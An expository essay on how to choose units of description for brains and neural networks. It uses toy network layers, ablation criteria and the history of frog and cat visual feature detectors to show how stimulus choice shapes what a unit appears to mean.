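# Units of Description for Brains and Neural Networks: Stimuli, Cells, Features, Circuits and Weights

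## What a unit of description is and what makes one adequate

Brains, computer chips and artificial neural networks all consist of many simple elements with many connections between them. Explaining how such a system produces its behaviour requires describing it in terms of parts, but the elements that are easiest to measure may not be the parts that explain the behaviour. A unit of description is whatever an account of the system treats as a single part, such as one nerve cell, a group of cells, one number inside a network, or a pattern spread over many numbers.

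Measuring every part of a system does not settle which units to describe it in. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) worked with a simulation of an early microprocessor that gives the state of all 3,510 transistors and the voltage on every wire. Engineering students learn to explain the same chip mostly without mentioning individual transistors, using registers that each hold one byte and an arithmetic unit that adds the contents of two registers. Jonas and Kording applied popular data analyses from neuroscience to the chip and found some structure, but they did not recover the engineers' explanation.

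Trained neural networks pose the same difficulty. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that anyone can then inspect every number inside it. In that sense a complete description exists, yet neither they nor anyone they know feels that they grasp how the trained network works. The human brain is harder to understand because nobody has such a description of it. It has about 86 billion cells with some 10,000 inputs each, according to *Hierarchies of description enable understanding of cognitive phenomena*.

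### Cells, networks and ablation

A nerve cell (a cell, for short) receives signals from other cells through junctions called synapses. When those signals push its voltage past a threshold, the cell sends out a spike, an electrical pulse lasting about a millisecond. A cell's spikes look much alike, so experimenters usually count them and compare the number per second under different stimuli.

"Neuron" here means only the artificial kind. A network consists of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix of weights, adds constants, and usually applies a fixed nonlinear function to each result separately. A common choice is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The layer's output for one input is its activation vector, and a neuron is one coordinate of that vector, taken after the nonlinear function. After training, the weights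 stay fixed while the activations change with every input, so an investigator can look for parts in either the weights or the activations.

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each token position, the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write out what a standard layer does to that vector. Without the normalisation steps, it comes to two additions:

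h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Attn is the sum of several attention heads. For each position, a head computes weights for the vectors at the positions in the text, transforms those vectors linearly, and adds their weighted sum to the stream. Heads therefore move information between positions. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block works on each position separately: MLP(h) = W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂. The matrix W₁ turns h into a much longer vector, the nonlinear function σ acts on each coordinate of that vector, and W₂ brings the result back to the length of the stream. The neurons of an MLP block are the coordinates of the longer vector. Because heads and MLP blocks only add to the stream, the stream at any depth equals the starting vector plus all earlier contributions, and an investigator can consider one contribution at a time.

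The usual way to test whether a part matters is ablation, which means removing the part and seeing what changes. In a network, "removing" a number means replacing it with another number. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) lists the possible replacements: zero, the number's average over many inputs, or its value on an input with a different correct answer.

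### Three choices behind one claim

Suppose an experimenter reports that a certain cell detects vertical edges. The report depends on three decisions that are easy to confuse. The experimenter chose which images to show, and may have left out the one that drives the cell hardest. They chose which area of the brain to record from and how many cells to record at once. And they chose to describe the single cell as the detector, when the same recordings might also have fit an account in which edges correspond to a pattern of firing across fifty cells.

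The choice of inputs limits what any measurement can find. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compare this to examining two iron filings, one magnetised and one not. The difference shows up only with a magnet, not when someone looks at the filings, weighs them or picks them up. Likewise, if a text's sentiment always changes with its topic in the data, no analysis of that data can separate what a network represents about sentiment from what it represents about topic.

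An investigator who has recorded every activation in a network must still decide which parts to name. Mueller and colleagues describe the trade-offs between layers, neurons and directions. A network has few layers, so searching them takes little computation, but each layer carries so much information that pointing to one explains little. Neurons are more numerous and still easy to test one by one, though many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things. There are infinitely many directions (weighted combinations of coordinates), and to find a useful one the investigator generally has to learn weightings that the original network does not contain.

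### A layer with two coordinates

A very small layer is enough to show how the choice of parts can vary while the measurements stay the same. Let a be 1 if a text is in French and 0 otherwise, and let b be 1 if the text mentions a dog and 0 otherwise. The layer computes two numbers:

h₁ = a + b

h₂ = a − b

| Input (a, b) | h₁ | h₂ | (h₁ + h₂)/2 | (h₁ − h₂)/2 | Both coordinates after a ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
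| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | (1, 1) |
| (0, 1) | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | (1, 0) |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | (2, 0) |

An observer can't determine from either coordinate alone whether the text is in French. The value h₁ = 1 occurs for a French text without a dog and for an English text with one, and h₂ = 0 occurs when both properties are present or both are absent. But half the sum of the coordinates is a, and half the difference is b. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) use a code for two properties, rotated by 45 degrees, that differs from this layer only in scale and the order of the coordinates. They conclude that the mixed responses are a property of the coordinate system. The layer has lost no information, and its two dimensions are enough to represent two properties.

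Suppose the next layer computes y = 3h₁ + h₂, which equals 4a + 2b. A programmer could rewrite the network so that the first layer outputs a and b directly and the second uses the weights 4 and 2 instead of 3 and 1, without changing any output. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the general case, in which applying any invertible matrix M to the activations and its inverse M⁻¹ to the weights that follow produces an identical model with different coordinates. So long as only linear steps follow, nothing in the network gives a reason to prefer h₁ and h₂ to a and b.

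Applying a ReLU to each coordinate removes this freedom. It turns the −1 in the second row of the table into 0, so half the sum of the coordinates is now ½, although a is 0. If the properties can take graded values, the inputs (0, 2) and (1, 1) both become (2, 0), and no later layer can tell them apart. If the layer's coordinates were a and b themselves, the ReLU would not change them, since neither is ever negative. The choice of axes therefore now affects what the network computes. Elhage and colleagues call axes that the architecture singles out in this way a privileged basis. The neurons of an MLP block have one, but the residual stream does not. A privileged basis makes it sensible to ask whether a single neuron has a clear meaning, but the neuron may not have one.

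### What makes a unit adequate

Researchers judge proposed units by several standards, and often by only one or two at a time.

| Criterion | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Unique | No other set of units does equally well |
| Complete | The units together leave nothing out |
| Indivisible | No unit breaks down into simpler ones |
| Causally effective | Changing a unit changes the system's behaviour as the account predicts |
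| Faithful | The account follows the steps the system really carries out, and not only its outputs |
| Short to state | The account is much shorter than a list of all weights and activations |
| Understandable | People who know the account can predict the system better |
| Valid on new inputs | The account holds for inputs that played no part in finding the units |

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it meets the first three criteria. In their experiments, sparse autoencoders, a popular method for learning units, did not produce a canonical set.

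Without its ReLU, the small layer can be described exactly in terms of either h₁ and h₂ or a and b, because each pair can be calculated from the other. Both descriptions are complete, and so is any other that uses two independent mixtures of a and b. Exact reconstruction is therefore a weak test of whether someone has found the right parts.

Indivisibility does not determine whether a and b or h₁ and h₂ are the basic pair, because h₁ is a sum of a and b, and a is half the sum of h₁ and h₂. Elhage and colleagues have the intuition that, in pictures, "cat" and "car" look like basic properties while "cat plus car" looks like a mixture, but the same algebra applies there. To call one pair basic, an investigator needs information from outside the layer, such as how often the properties occur.

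Which account is shorter also depends on that information. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) argues that a trained network ought to have some description more compressed than its full list of weights and activity values, though a satisfying one isn't guaranteed. One way to measure an account's length is to count the parts that are nonzero for a typical input. Suppose that French and dogs each appear in one text out of ten, independently. Describing a text then takes an average of 0.20 nonzero parts using a and b, and 0.37 using h₁ and h₂. If each appears in nine texts out of ten, the averages are 1.80 and 1.17, so h₁ and h₂, which looked like mixtures, give the shorter account.

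Ablation also separates the two descriptions. Fixing h₁ at zero changes the output from 4a + 2b to a − b, which reduces the effect of French and makes the mention of a dog lower the output instead of raising it. Removing the direction for a leaves 2b, so only the effect of French disappears. Only the second intervention has an effect that matches a property anyone would name. Besides checking whether an intervention disrupts a behaviour, Barez and colleagues therefore measure how much of the behaviour survives when only the proposed part is active, and how far the intervention leaves other behaviours unchanged. A weak effect can also mislead, because, as Mueller and colleagues note, other attention heads can compensate when an experimenter ablates one, and a part that contributed to the output may then seem to do nothing.

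With the ReLU in place, a description in terms of a and b can fail on faithfulness and on validity for new inputs. The network now computes 3·max(0, a + b) + max(0, a − b). An investigator who tests only French texts will find that the formula 4a + 2b always gives the right output, 4 without a dog and 6 with one, and may conclude that the network weighs the two properties separately. But an English text about a dog produces 3, where the formula predicts 2. The formula fails because it matched the outputs for French texts without following the steps that produced them. An account in terms of the two neurons would have predicted the new output correctly, but it would have had to refer to "French plus dog" and "French minus dog, if positive".

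Shi and colleagues grade claims on a six-level scale with this kind of failure in mind. At the lowest level, a decoder can extract information about a property from the activations. Higher levels include recovering the directions themselves, replacing the activations with a reconstruction without harming the model's behaviour, and showing that interventions work through the claimed pathway. At the highest level, the account predicts the results of changes it was not fitted to. Success at one level does not guarantee success at the levels below it, and may leave other levels untested.

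Understandability is a separate criterion. Barez and colleagues propose to measure it by how much more often people correctly predict a model's behaviour with the explanation than without it. They also allow that a network may use stable, reusable concepts for which people have no words. If it does, the most faithful units will differ from the most understandable ones, and investigators may have to decide which matters more for their purpose. Mueller and colleagues draw that conclusion about units in general. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, go further and question whether a network has one true decomposition.

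### The word "feature"

Researchers use "feature" for at least two kinds of thing, structures inside the model and properties of the input. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) defines features as directions in activation space that correspond to interpretable concepts. Joshi and colleagues define a feature simply as a subspace, and leave it to further experiments to determine whether it means anything. For Barez and colleagues, a feature is a geometric structure of any shape in the model that predicts a concept and affects its expression. Leask and colleagues use the word for an interpretable property of the input that the model computes. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions: any function of the input, any property that people can understand, and any property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. They had the last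 in mind when writing, but acknowledged that it is slightly circular.

Williams and colleagues trace the confusion to a distinction philosophers already make between the vehicle of a representation, the internal state that carries information, and its content, what the information is about. Here "feature" means the content, a property of the input that the system represents internally, however the system stores it. In the small layer, being in French is a feature, half the sum of h₁ and h₂ is the direction that carries it, and max(0, h₁) is a neuron that responds to two features.

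## How the choice of stimuli produced the first feature detectors

Between 1938 and 1964, physiologists who recorded from single cells in the visual systems of frogs, cats and rabbits described those cells in increasingly specific terms. The earliest accounts sorted cells by whether they fired when a light went on or when it went off. Later accounts treated some cells as feature detectors, meaning cells whose firing signals that a particular thing is in view, such as a moving edge, a curved outline or an insect. Much of the difference between the accounts came from the stimuli the experimenters chose, although the species, the recording methods and the part of the visual system also varied.

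In all these animals, light falls on the rods and cones, the receptor cells at the back of the eye. These send signals through a layer of connecting cells to the ganglion cells, whose long fibres form the optic nerve. A recording from one fibre of the nerve is therefore a recording of one ganglion cell's output. In the frog, these fibres run to the tectum, part of the midbrain. In the cat, many of them lead through one relay to the striate cortex, at the back of the brain.

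### Spots of light on the frog's retina

In 1938 the physiologist H. K. Hartline described how single optic nerve fibres in the frog respond to light (reprinted in Ratliff, *Studies on Excitation and Inhibition in the Retina*, 1974). He removed a large bullfrog's eye, cut away the front half of the eye, and split the thin bundles of fibres on the inner surface of the retina until only one fibre in a bundle was still active. He then focused a spot of light on the retina and switched it on and off.

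Fewer than 20 per cent of the fibres fired when the light came on and kept firing, more slowly, until it went off. At least half fired a short burst when the light came on and another when it went off, but were silent in between. About 30 per cent fired only after the light went off. Physiologists now call these ON, ON-OFF and OFF fibres. Each fibre kept its type when Hartline changed the brightness of the spot, the temperature, or the time the eye had spent in the dark, so he took the type to be a fixed property of the ganglion cell.

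These types depend a good deal on the test. A light that only goes on and off lets an experimenter check whether a fibre fires at the onset and whether it fires at the end. The three types are fibres that fire at the onset, at the end, or at both. A fibre that fired at neither would have been hard to tell from a dead one. Hartline did not treat the types as rigid, and he reported intermediate fibres. In a foreword to the 1974 collection, he wrote that there were evidently many types he had not seen in those first studies.

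Hartline also gave physiology the term "receptive field", for the region of the retina that must receive light for a given fibre to respond. To map one, he moved a spot 50 micrometres wide around the retina and marked where the fibre stopped responding. At full brightness, one ON-OFF fibre responded to the spot anywhere in an area about a millimetre across. At a hundredth of that brightness the area was much smaller, and at a thousandth the fibre did not respond. The edge of a field therefore depended on the stimulus, and Hartline insisted that any description of a field must give the size and brightness of the spot and the eye's adaptation to light. Nelson's *Visual Responses of Ganglion Cells* calls the receptive field a "nearly definable" concept.

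Within the field, Hartline found a simple rule for the weakest light that would make a fibre fire:

area of the spot × intensity of the light = constant

A spot with four times the area needed only a quarter of the intensity to trigger a response. This suggests that a ganglion cell adds up light from many receptors, with the most weight on those in the middle of its receptive field. Hartline also noticed that ON-OFF and OFF fibres fired when he shifted a spot by a few micrometres, or when he moved a narrow band of shadow across an evenly lit retina. But he did not use movement to classify the fibres.

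### Centre and surround

Kuffler (1953), in *Discharge Patterns and Functional Organization of Mammalian Retina*, also used small spots, but on anaesthetised or decerebrate cats whose eyes were still in place. He projected the spots through the cat's lens and touched the surface of the retina with a fine electrode to record from a ganglion cell. He could control the background lighting separately from the spots.

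Hartline had found that a fibre in the frog gave the same type of response wherever in its field the spot fell, but in Kuffler's cells the type of response depended on the spot's position. One cell gave an ON response when a spot 0.2 millimetres wide lit the middle of its field, an OFF response when the same spot was half a millimetre away, and both in between. Many cells had an ON centre and an OFF surround, and others had the reverse, so ON and OFF became names for regions of a field.

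The ON centre and OFF surround opposed each other. Kuffler flashed two spots of light together, one in the centre and one 0.6 millimetres away in the surround. The OFF response disappeared and the ON response became slightly weaker. When he dimmed the central spot and brightened the other, the ON response disappeared instead. Because light in one place could suppress the effect of light in another, he widened the definition of the receptive field to include areas that change a cell's firing even if light there alone never makes the cell fire.

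A cell's apparent type now depended on the test conditions. Kuffler could change a cell's response from ON to ON-OFF by widening the spot from 0.2 to 3 millimetres, dimming the background, brightening the spot, or moving it by about 0.4 millimetres. Against a bright background, some cells gave only ON or only OFF responses to small spots, so an experimenter who worked only in those conditions would have classed them as pure ON or pure OFF cells. When Kuffler dimmed the background and searched carefully, he found both components in every field. Enroth-Cugell and Robson (1984) trace the basic modern picture of ganglion cells largely to these recordings.

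A real difference between frogs and cats may explain some of the disagreement with Hartline, but not all of it, because Barlow (1953), in *Summation and inhibition in the frog's retina*, found a similar opposition in frogs. In OFF fibres, removing light from the edge of the field added to the effect of removing it from the middle. In ON-OFF fibres, however, a light that came on at the far edge of the field greatly weakened the burst that a light in the centre produced. ON-OFF fibres therefore seemed to register uneven lighting across their fields, which a single central spot could not have shown. Barlow also found these fibres extremely sensitive to movement. According to Ratliff, Barlow noted that some frog ganglion cells respond best to small stimuli, and called them "fly detectors".

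### Showing the frog more than spots

In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (1959), Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues questioned the reliance on spots of light as stimuli. They took the work of Hartline and Barlow to imply that the eye sends the brain three blurred images: one of places where the light has dimmed, one of places where it has brightened, and one of moving edges. They found this hard to accept because the frog would get two complementary images of equally poor resolution, and its fine receptor mosaic would serve no purpose. A frog has about a million receptors but only half a million ganglion cells, and each ganglion cell receives signals from many thousands of receptors, which is a poor arrangement for sending an image point by point.

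Lettvin and colleagues thought earlier work assumed that the eye mainly senses light and sends the brain a kind of copy of its distribution. Under that assumption, spots are a sensible stimulus, because an image is a collection of points of light and the response to each point should help to predict the response to the whole. Lettvin and colleagues proposed instead that the retina itself detects patterns of light that correspond to particular relations in the visible world. In that case, they wrote, the laws found with spots "may be true and yet, in a sense, be misleading". A bright spot has a size, a contrast with its surroundings, and an edge with a certain shape and curvature, as well as an intensity. An experimenter who brightens the spot and sees the cell fire faster has found a true law about intensity, even though the cell may be responding to the edge.

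"What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain" compares interpreting the eye's signals to decoding the reports of a man who watches the clouds for a weather station. Someone who can see the same sky can soon work out his code. The man does see a distribution of light, but if his vocabulary consists of words for kinds of cloud, flashing lights at him will never reveal the code.

Lettvin and his colleagues planned to record from single fibres in the frog's intact optic nerve while showing it as many kinds of things as they could, including things it would eat, things it would flee, and geometrical figures, both moving and still. They would then look for what the effective stimuli had in common and for an anatomical basis for any groups of fibres they found. The frog suited this plan because it takes little notice of anything stationary. It will starve surrounded by food that does not move, and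 it will leap at any object the size of an insect or worm that moves like one. Its eyes do not turn to follow prey, so an object stays in the part of the retina where the experimenter puts it.

Lettvin and colleagues surrounded the frog's field of view with an aluminium hemisphere 14 inches across and matte grey on the inside. They attached objects to small magnets on the inner surface and moved them by hand with a large magnet on the outside. The frog lay still, and one degree of its visual field covered about 3 millimetres of the hemisphere. A disk on a magnet could enter a receptive field from any side, stop there, jerk and leave, unlike a spot that goes on and off.

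They found four groups of fibres and described each by the operation it performs on the image.

| Operation | Width of field | Effective stimulus | Response to switching the general lighting | Hartline's type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sustained contrast detection | About 2° | A sharp edge, moving or at rest, lighter or darker than the background | None, unless an edge is already in the field | ON |
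| Net convexity detection | Larger, about 7° in one example | A small dark object that moves into the field | None | No counterpart given |
| Moving-edge detection | About 12° | Any visible edge, but only while it moves | Two or three spikes | ON-OFF |
| Net dimming detection | About 15° | Darkening, especially near the centre | A long discharge when the light goes off | OFF |

The contrast detectors show how a law based on responses to spots of light can mislead. When a lighting pattern with a sharp contrast comes on inside its field, a contrast detector responds exactly as Hartline's ON fibres did. When the general lighting comes on with no edge in the field, it does not respond. Hartline's description was accurate for his stimuli, but turning on a small spot introduces an edge along with the light. Only stimuli that separate the two show that the fibre needs the edge.

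### The convexity detector

Lettvin and colleagues considered the convexity detectors the most remarkable elements in the optic nerve. Each of these fibres responds when an object about 3 degrees wide or smaller crosses its receptive field. If the object enters and stays, the fibre keeps firing for a long time, but a tenth of a second of darkness stops the firing, and it does not resume when the light returns.

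The fibre's response depends on the shape of the boundary that enters its field, so it is not simply a measure of how much of the field is dark. When a dark square 8 degrees on each side moved through a field 7 degrees wide with one edge in front, the fibre did not respond. When the same square moved through with a corner in front, the fibre responded well. In general, the response grew as the object's outline became more sharply curved, until the object was about half the width of the field. Smaller objects still produced a good response when they stopped in the field, but the response to objects passing through began to shrink when they were less than about 1 degree wide.

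The object also has to move relative to its background. A pattern of closely spaced dots that moves as a whole produces little or no response, but if one dot moves differently from the rest, the fibre responds as if that dot were alone. Lettvin and colleagues also showed this with a large colour photograph of flowers and grass, taken from a frog's point of view. Waving the photograph in front of the eye produced no response. Moving a fly-sized object, 1 degree wide, over the part of the picture inside the receptive field produced an excellent response. When they fixed the object to the photograph and moved the two together, the fibre did not respond.

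Dimming the lighting to less than a three-hundredth of its full strength changed the fibre's response very little. A grey disk only slightly darker than the background produced a stronger response than a disk with a very dark centre that faded gradually into the background, because the fibre needs a clear edge. Objects lighter than the background had almost no effect unless they were raised enough to cast a slight shadow.

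Lettvin and colleagues also had anatomical evidence for their four groups, so the grouping did not rest only on their choice of objects. In the tectum, the four kinds of fibre end at four different depths, and each layer contains a continuous map of the retina, aligned with the other three. The experimenters cut the optic nerve in a few frogs, and about three months later the fibres had grown back to their original regions and layers. The fibres also conduct at different speeds, ranging from 20–50 centimetres a second in the contrast and convexity groups to about 10 metres a second in the dimming group. The division between contrast and convexity detectors is the weakest, because their layers are less clearly separate than the others and some fibres behaved in intermediate ways, for instance by responding to very slightly curved edges. The anatomy also does not show that "convexity" is the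 right description of what one of the groups does.

### From spots to bars in the cat's cortex

Hubel and Wiesel (1959), in *Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex*, applied Kuffler's approach to a later stage of the visual pathway. They reasoned that the patterns of light that best drive cells at one stage might not best drive cells at the next, and hoped that comparing the stages would show what each contributes to perception. They recorded from single cells in the cortex of anaesthetised cats and, like Kuffler, mapped their receptive fields with small spots of light.

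The cortical fields still had regions where light raised a cell's firing and regions where light lowered it, but these lay side by side instead of in rings. In a common arrangement, a long narrow strip of one kind had regions of the other kind on either side. If the strip is excitatory, a bar of light that fits it should excite the cell more than a spot would, because the bar lights the strip's whole length. If the bar is rotated by 90 degrees, most of it falls on the inhibitory regions, so the cell may not fire at all, although the amount of light is the same. Lighting the whole field has little effect because the two kinds of region largely cancel each other out.

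Hubel and Wiesel discovered this preference by accident, according to a well-known story that Hubel himself told in his 1981 Nobel lecture, though he was describing events more than twenty years old. He recalled that they had worked on one cell for hours with little success when it suddenly began to fire rapidly as they inserted a glass slide with a black dot on it. The cell was responding to the faint straight shadow that the edge of the glass cast on the retina, rather than to the dot, and it responded only when the shadow was within a narrow range of orientations. The accident led them to try lines, but the evidence that cortical cells prefer particular orientations comes from the systematic tests that followed.

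In 1962 Hubel and Wiesel divided cortical cells into simple and complex cells, according to whether responses to spots of light could predict responses to other shapes. A simple cell had to have separate excitatory and inhibitory regions on a map made with spots. Light in two parts of the same region had to add up, light in opposing regions had to cancel, and the map had to predict the cell's responses to bars and edges, including moving ones. A cell was complex if no such map could predict its responses. A typical complex cell fired to a bar at its preferred angle almost anywhere in its field, while small spots had little effect.

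Complex cells therefore got their name partly because a prediction failed. An experimenter using only spots would probably have classified many of them as unresponsive or erratic. Hubel and Wiesel suggested that a complex cell receives input from many simple cells that prefer the same angle at slightly different positions, which would explain why the exact position of the bar hardly matters. Their recordings made this wiring plausible but did not trace the connections. Experiments with gratings, noise and natural images later reopened the question of whether bars are the best stimulus for either kind of cell.

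### What the names asserted

Lettvin and colleagues named each fibre after the quality that excites it most, and took the fibre to measure how much of that quality a stimulus contains. They were tempted to call the convexity detectors "bug perceivers". These fibres respond best when a small dark object enters the field, stops, and then moves about intermittently, whatever the lighting and whether or not the background moves. Lettvin and colleagues asked whether anyone could better describe a system for detecting an accessible bug.

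Such a search can miss the best stimulus, and Lettvin and colleagues knew that they could not test every possibility. They wrote that to isolate the effect of curvature, they would have to try at least every configuration of three spots moving in many ways. They preferred to describe the operations as simply as they could and to look for the underlying steps in the connecting cells of the retina.

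Five years later Barlow, Hill and Levick (1964) published a study of rabbit ganglion cells that respond selectively to the direction and speed of movement. Near the end of the discussion, they said that they largely agreed with the ideas of Lettvin's group, "but we do not feel happy with the names they give their units" (quoted in Improbable Research's *Other-name calling by scientists*). They did not dispute the group's recordings in that sentence.

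The recordings of the convexity detector show which of a set of disks, squares, dots and pictures made a fibre fire, and how strongly. The name "convexity detector" also implies that the outline's curvature determines the response, even for shapes that nobody showed the frog. Ratliff reports that Gaze and Jacobson disputed this in 1963. They argued that the response depends on a particular balance of excitation and inhibition, which both straight and convex edges can produce under the right conditions.

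Ratliff explains how a preference for corners could arise without any measurement of curvature, if each active point on the retina inhibits its neighbours. In a retina simplified to a square grid, each point that a dark shape covers starts with a score of 8 and loses 1 for every covered point among its eight neighbours. Points in the middle of a large square end up with 0, points along its straight sides with 3, and points at its corners with 5. A small isolated dot keeps all 8. If the ganglion cell fires whenever some point scores above 4, it will respond to dots and corners but not to the side of a large square, which agrees with the test with the 8-degree square. However, it will also respond to a straight line, one point wide, that runs right across the field. The line has no curvature, but each of its points has only two covered neighbours and so keeps a score of 6. The name "convexity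 detector" would therefore fit the cell's responses to the first set of stimuli but not its response to the line.

The name "bug perceiver" also implies a purpose for the signal. Lettvin and colleagues had good reason to suspect a connection with feeding, because frogs readily leap at small moving objects. But their frogs lay still during the recordings, so the experiments did not show that these fibres cause a frog to strike at prey, or that it would fail to strike without them. Ratliff cites later work by Reuter, who found that cells responding to small dark spots are numerous in adult frogs, which hunt small invertebrates, and rare in tadpoles, which feed mainly on algae and on microscopic or dead animals. Metamorphosis changes much else about the animal, so this correlation doesn't prove a link with feeding, but it makes one more likely. It still doesn't justify the word "perceiver",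 because the firing of one fibre doesn't show that the frog perceives a bug as such.

Barlow and Levick (1965), in *The Mechanism of Directionally Selective Units in Rabbit's Retina*, used a name that stays closer to the measurement. They called a unit "directionally selective" if it fires vigorously when something moves one way across its field and not when the same thing moves the opposite way. Anyone can check this by reversing the movement. The name implies nothing about what the rabbit does with the signal or what causes the selectivity. Their experiments on the cause suggested that inhibition spreads unevenly across the retina, so that it trails behind an object moving in the preferred direction but arrives in time to cancel the excitation from an object moving the other way.

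Even a carefully chosen name for a cell describes only the properties that someone has tested. Ratliff observed that experimenters' interests often shape their choice of stimuli, and that many ganglion cells fit equally well into several published classes. He suspected that the supposedly specialized cells all used variations of one process, in which a cell combines opposing excitation and inhibition over space and time.

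## Why a unit's apparent meaning depends on the inputs tried

Physiologists say that a cell "prefers" a stimulus when it fires more to that stimulus than to others, but the comparison covers only the stimuli shown in the experiment. Testing more stimuli may reveal one that the cell responds to more strongly. Lettvin's group changed the description of the frog's ganglion cells by showing moving objects as well as spots. The same limit applies to neurons and directions in a network, although an investigator can test far more inputs on a network than on an animal.

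Suppose a cell's receptive field consists of five parallel strips with the weights (1, −2, 3, −2, 1). The cell multiplies the light on each strip by that strip's weight, adds the results, and fires in proportion to the total if it is positive. Light counts as 1 if it is brighter than the background, 0 if it is equally bright, and −1 if it is darker.

| Stimulus | Light on the five strips | Response |
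|---|---|---|
| Even light | (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) | 1 |
| Edge | (1, 1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 |
| Wide bar | (0, 1, 1, 1, 0) | 0 |
| Narrow bar | (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) | 3 |
| Grating (alternating stripes) | (1, −1, 1, −1, 1) | 9 |

After trying only the first four stimuli, an experimenter will call this cell a detector of narrow bars, but will probably call it a stripe detector after adding the grating.

The comparison favours the grating, because it differs from the background on all five strips and the bar on only one. The experimenter could correct for this by fixing the sum of the squared light values at 1. The bar then still gives 3, the grating gives 4.0, and stripes that fade towards the sides in proportion to the weights give 4.4, the highest response possible under that limit. If the experimenter instead limits how far any single strip may differ from the background, the full-strength grating gives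 the highest response. The result of even a search through every possible stimulus would therefore depend on which stimuli count as equally strong.

### Bars, gratings and object boundaries

Albrecht, De Valois and Thorell made this comparison in 1980 with real cells in the visual cortex of cats and monkeys. Since Hubel and Wiesel, many physiologists had thought bars and edges were the best stimuli for these cells. Albrecht and his colleagues compared bars of different widths with gratings of different spatial frequencies (the number of stripes per degree of the visual field). The cells were more selective for the frequency of a grating than for the width of a bar, and they generally responded more strongly to the best grating than to the best bar. In later recordings from macaques, De Valois, Albrecht and Thorell (1982) again used both gratings and bars, including some of limited length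 and width, as well as edges.

These results count against the name "bar detector", but they are weaker evidence that the cells break images down into frequencies. The five-strip cell also responds best to a grating, and it only adds up weighted light. The responses of any such cell to gratings of every frequency and position determine its responses to bars, and vice versa. The two descriptions therefore make different predictions only where a cell departs from simple addition.

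*Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* has since enlarged the set of stimuli again, adding images in which an object and its background each contain a grating, with a natural outline between them. The images were tested on computer models of cells in the primary visual cortex (V1, also called the striate cortex). Of these model cells, 99.1 per cent responded more strongly to an image with an object boundary than to a single grating. In contrast, 83.3 per cent of simulated textbook simple cells and 75 per cent of simulated textbook complex cells responded more strongly to a single grating. This makes it unlikely that the boundary images produce stronger responses merely because they contain more contrast. Some kind of image outside the set might still produce a stronger response.

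A test can also make a cell look selective when it isn't. Experimenters who study the superior colliculus, the mammalian counterpart of the frog's tectum, often show gratings through a window on a screen. In mice, the orientations the cells seemed to prefer changed with the window's size and shape. *Orientation Maps in Mouse Superior Colliculus Explained by Population Model* models these changes using simulated cells with circular receptive fields and no orientation preference. The changes probably occur because the window's border adds an edge, and a cell near the border receives a different pattern of light depending on whether the grating's stripes run along the border or across it.

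### Averaging the noise before each spike

White-noise mapping avoids choosing between bars and gratings. The experimenter shows a rapid series of frames in which every pixel's brightness is random, and then averages the frames that came shortly before a spike. The result is the spike-triggered average:

STA(τ) = (1/N) Σₙ s(tₙ − τ)

N is the number of spikes, tₙ is the time of the nth spike, τ is a delay, and s(t) lists the brightness of each pixel at time t, relative to the mean. A pixel that has no effect on the cell is bright before a spike as often as it is dark, so it averages out to zero. If the cell's firing rate is some function f of the weighted sum w · s, and the noise follows a normal distribution, the expected result is

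STA ∝ E[f′(w · s)] w

Here f′ is the slope of f, and E is the average over the noise. If firing never falls as the weighted sum grows, and sometimes rises, the average slope is positive, so the method recovers the shape of the receptive field.

Spike-triggered averaging can fail completely for complex cells. A common model of such a cell squares two weighted sums and adds the results, giving a firing rate of (w₁ · s)² + (w₂ · s)². A frame and its photographic negative then produce the same response. White noise contains both equally often, so they cancel and the spike-triggered average is zero, even if the cell fires vigorously. An experimenter who looked only at the average would find no receptive field. Calculating how the frames before spikes vary, as well as their mean, can recover the two sets of weights, but it can miss a cell that depends on more complicated combinations of pixels.

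Random noise also cannot cover the range of possible images in practice. Olshausen calculates in *What is the other 85% of V1 doing?* that a patch of 8 by 8 pixels with 64 levels of grey can take 2³⁸⁴ forms, which is more than 10¹⁰⁰. Random noise almost never produces long edges or recognisable objects.

Olshausen and three colleagues tested whether maps made with such patterns predict responses to more natural images. They mapped cells in the visual cortex of anaesthetised cats with a pseudo-random pattern, then recorded the same cells while showing the cats films. To predict a cell's response to a film, they passed the map's output through a nonlinear function that they had fitted to the cell's response to that same film. Although this fitting favoured the predictions, the correlation between predicted and actual firing was well below 0.5 for most cells. It reached 0.79 in one cell and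 was close to zero in several others.

Olshausen and David Field used evidence of this kind to estimate how much of V1 remains unexplained. They judged that physiologists had adequately sampled about 40 per cent of its cells, and that models could explain 30 to 40 per cent of the variance in those cells' responses. Multiplying the two gives 12 to 16 per cent, which leaves roughly 85 per cent of V1's function not understood. They reached a similar figure in a 2005 review.

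Olshausen lists five problems behind the estimate. First, electrodes tend to pick up cells with large spikes and high firing rates, and experimenters tend to keep the cells that respond to their stimuli. He thinks low firing rates alone cause 50 to 60 per cent of cells to be missed. Second, the usual stimuli are bars, spots and gratings. Third, researchers have more incentive to show where a theory works than where it fails, and he asks whether "simple" and "complex" cells are real categories or a result of testing cells with bars. Fourth, much of a cell's input comes from other cortical cells, so its response depends on context. Fifth, responses to natural scenes differ from what the models predict.

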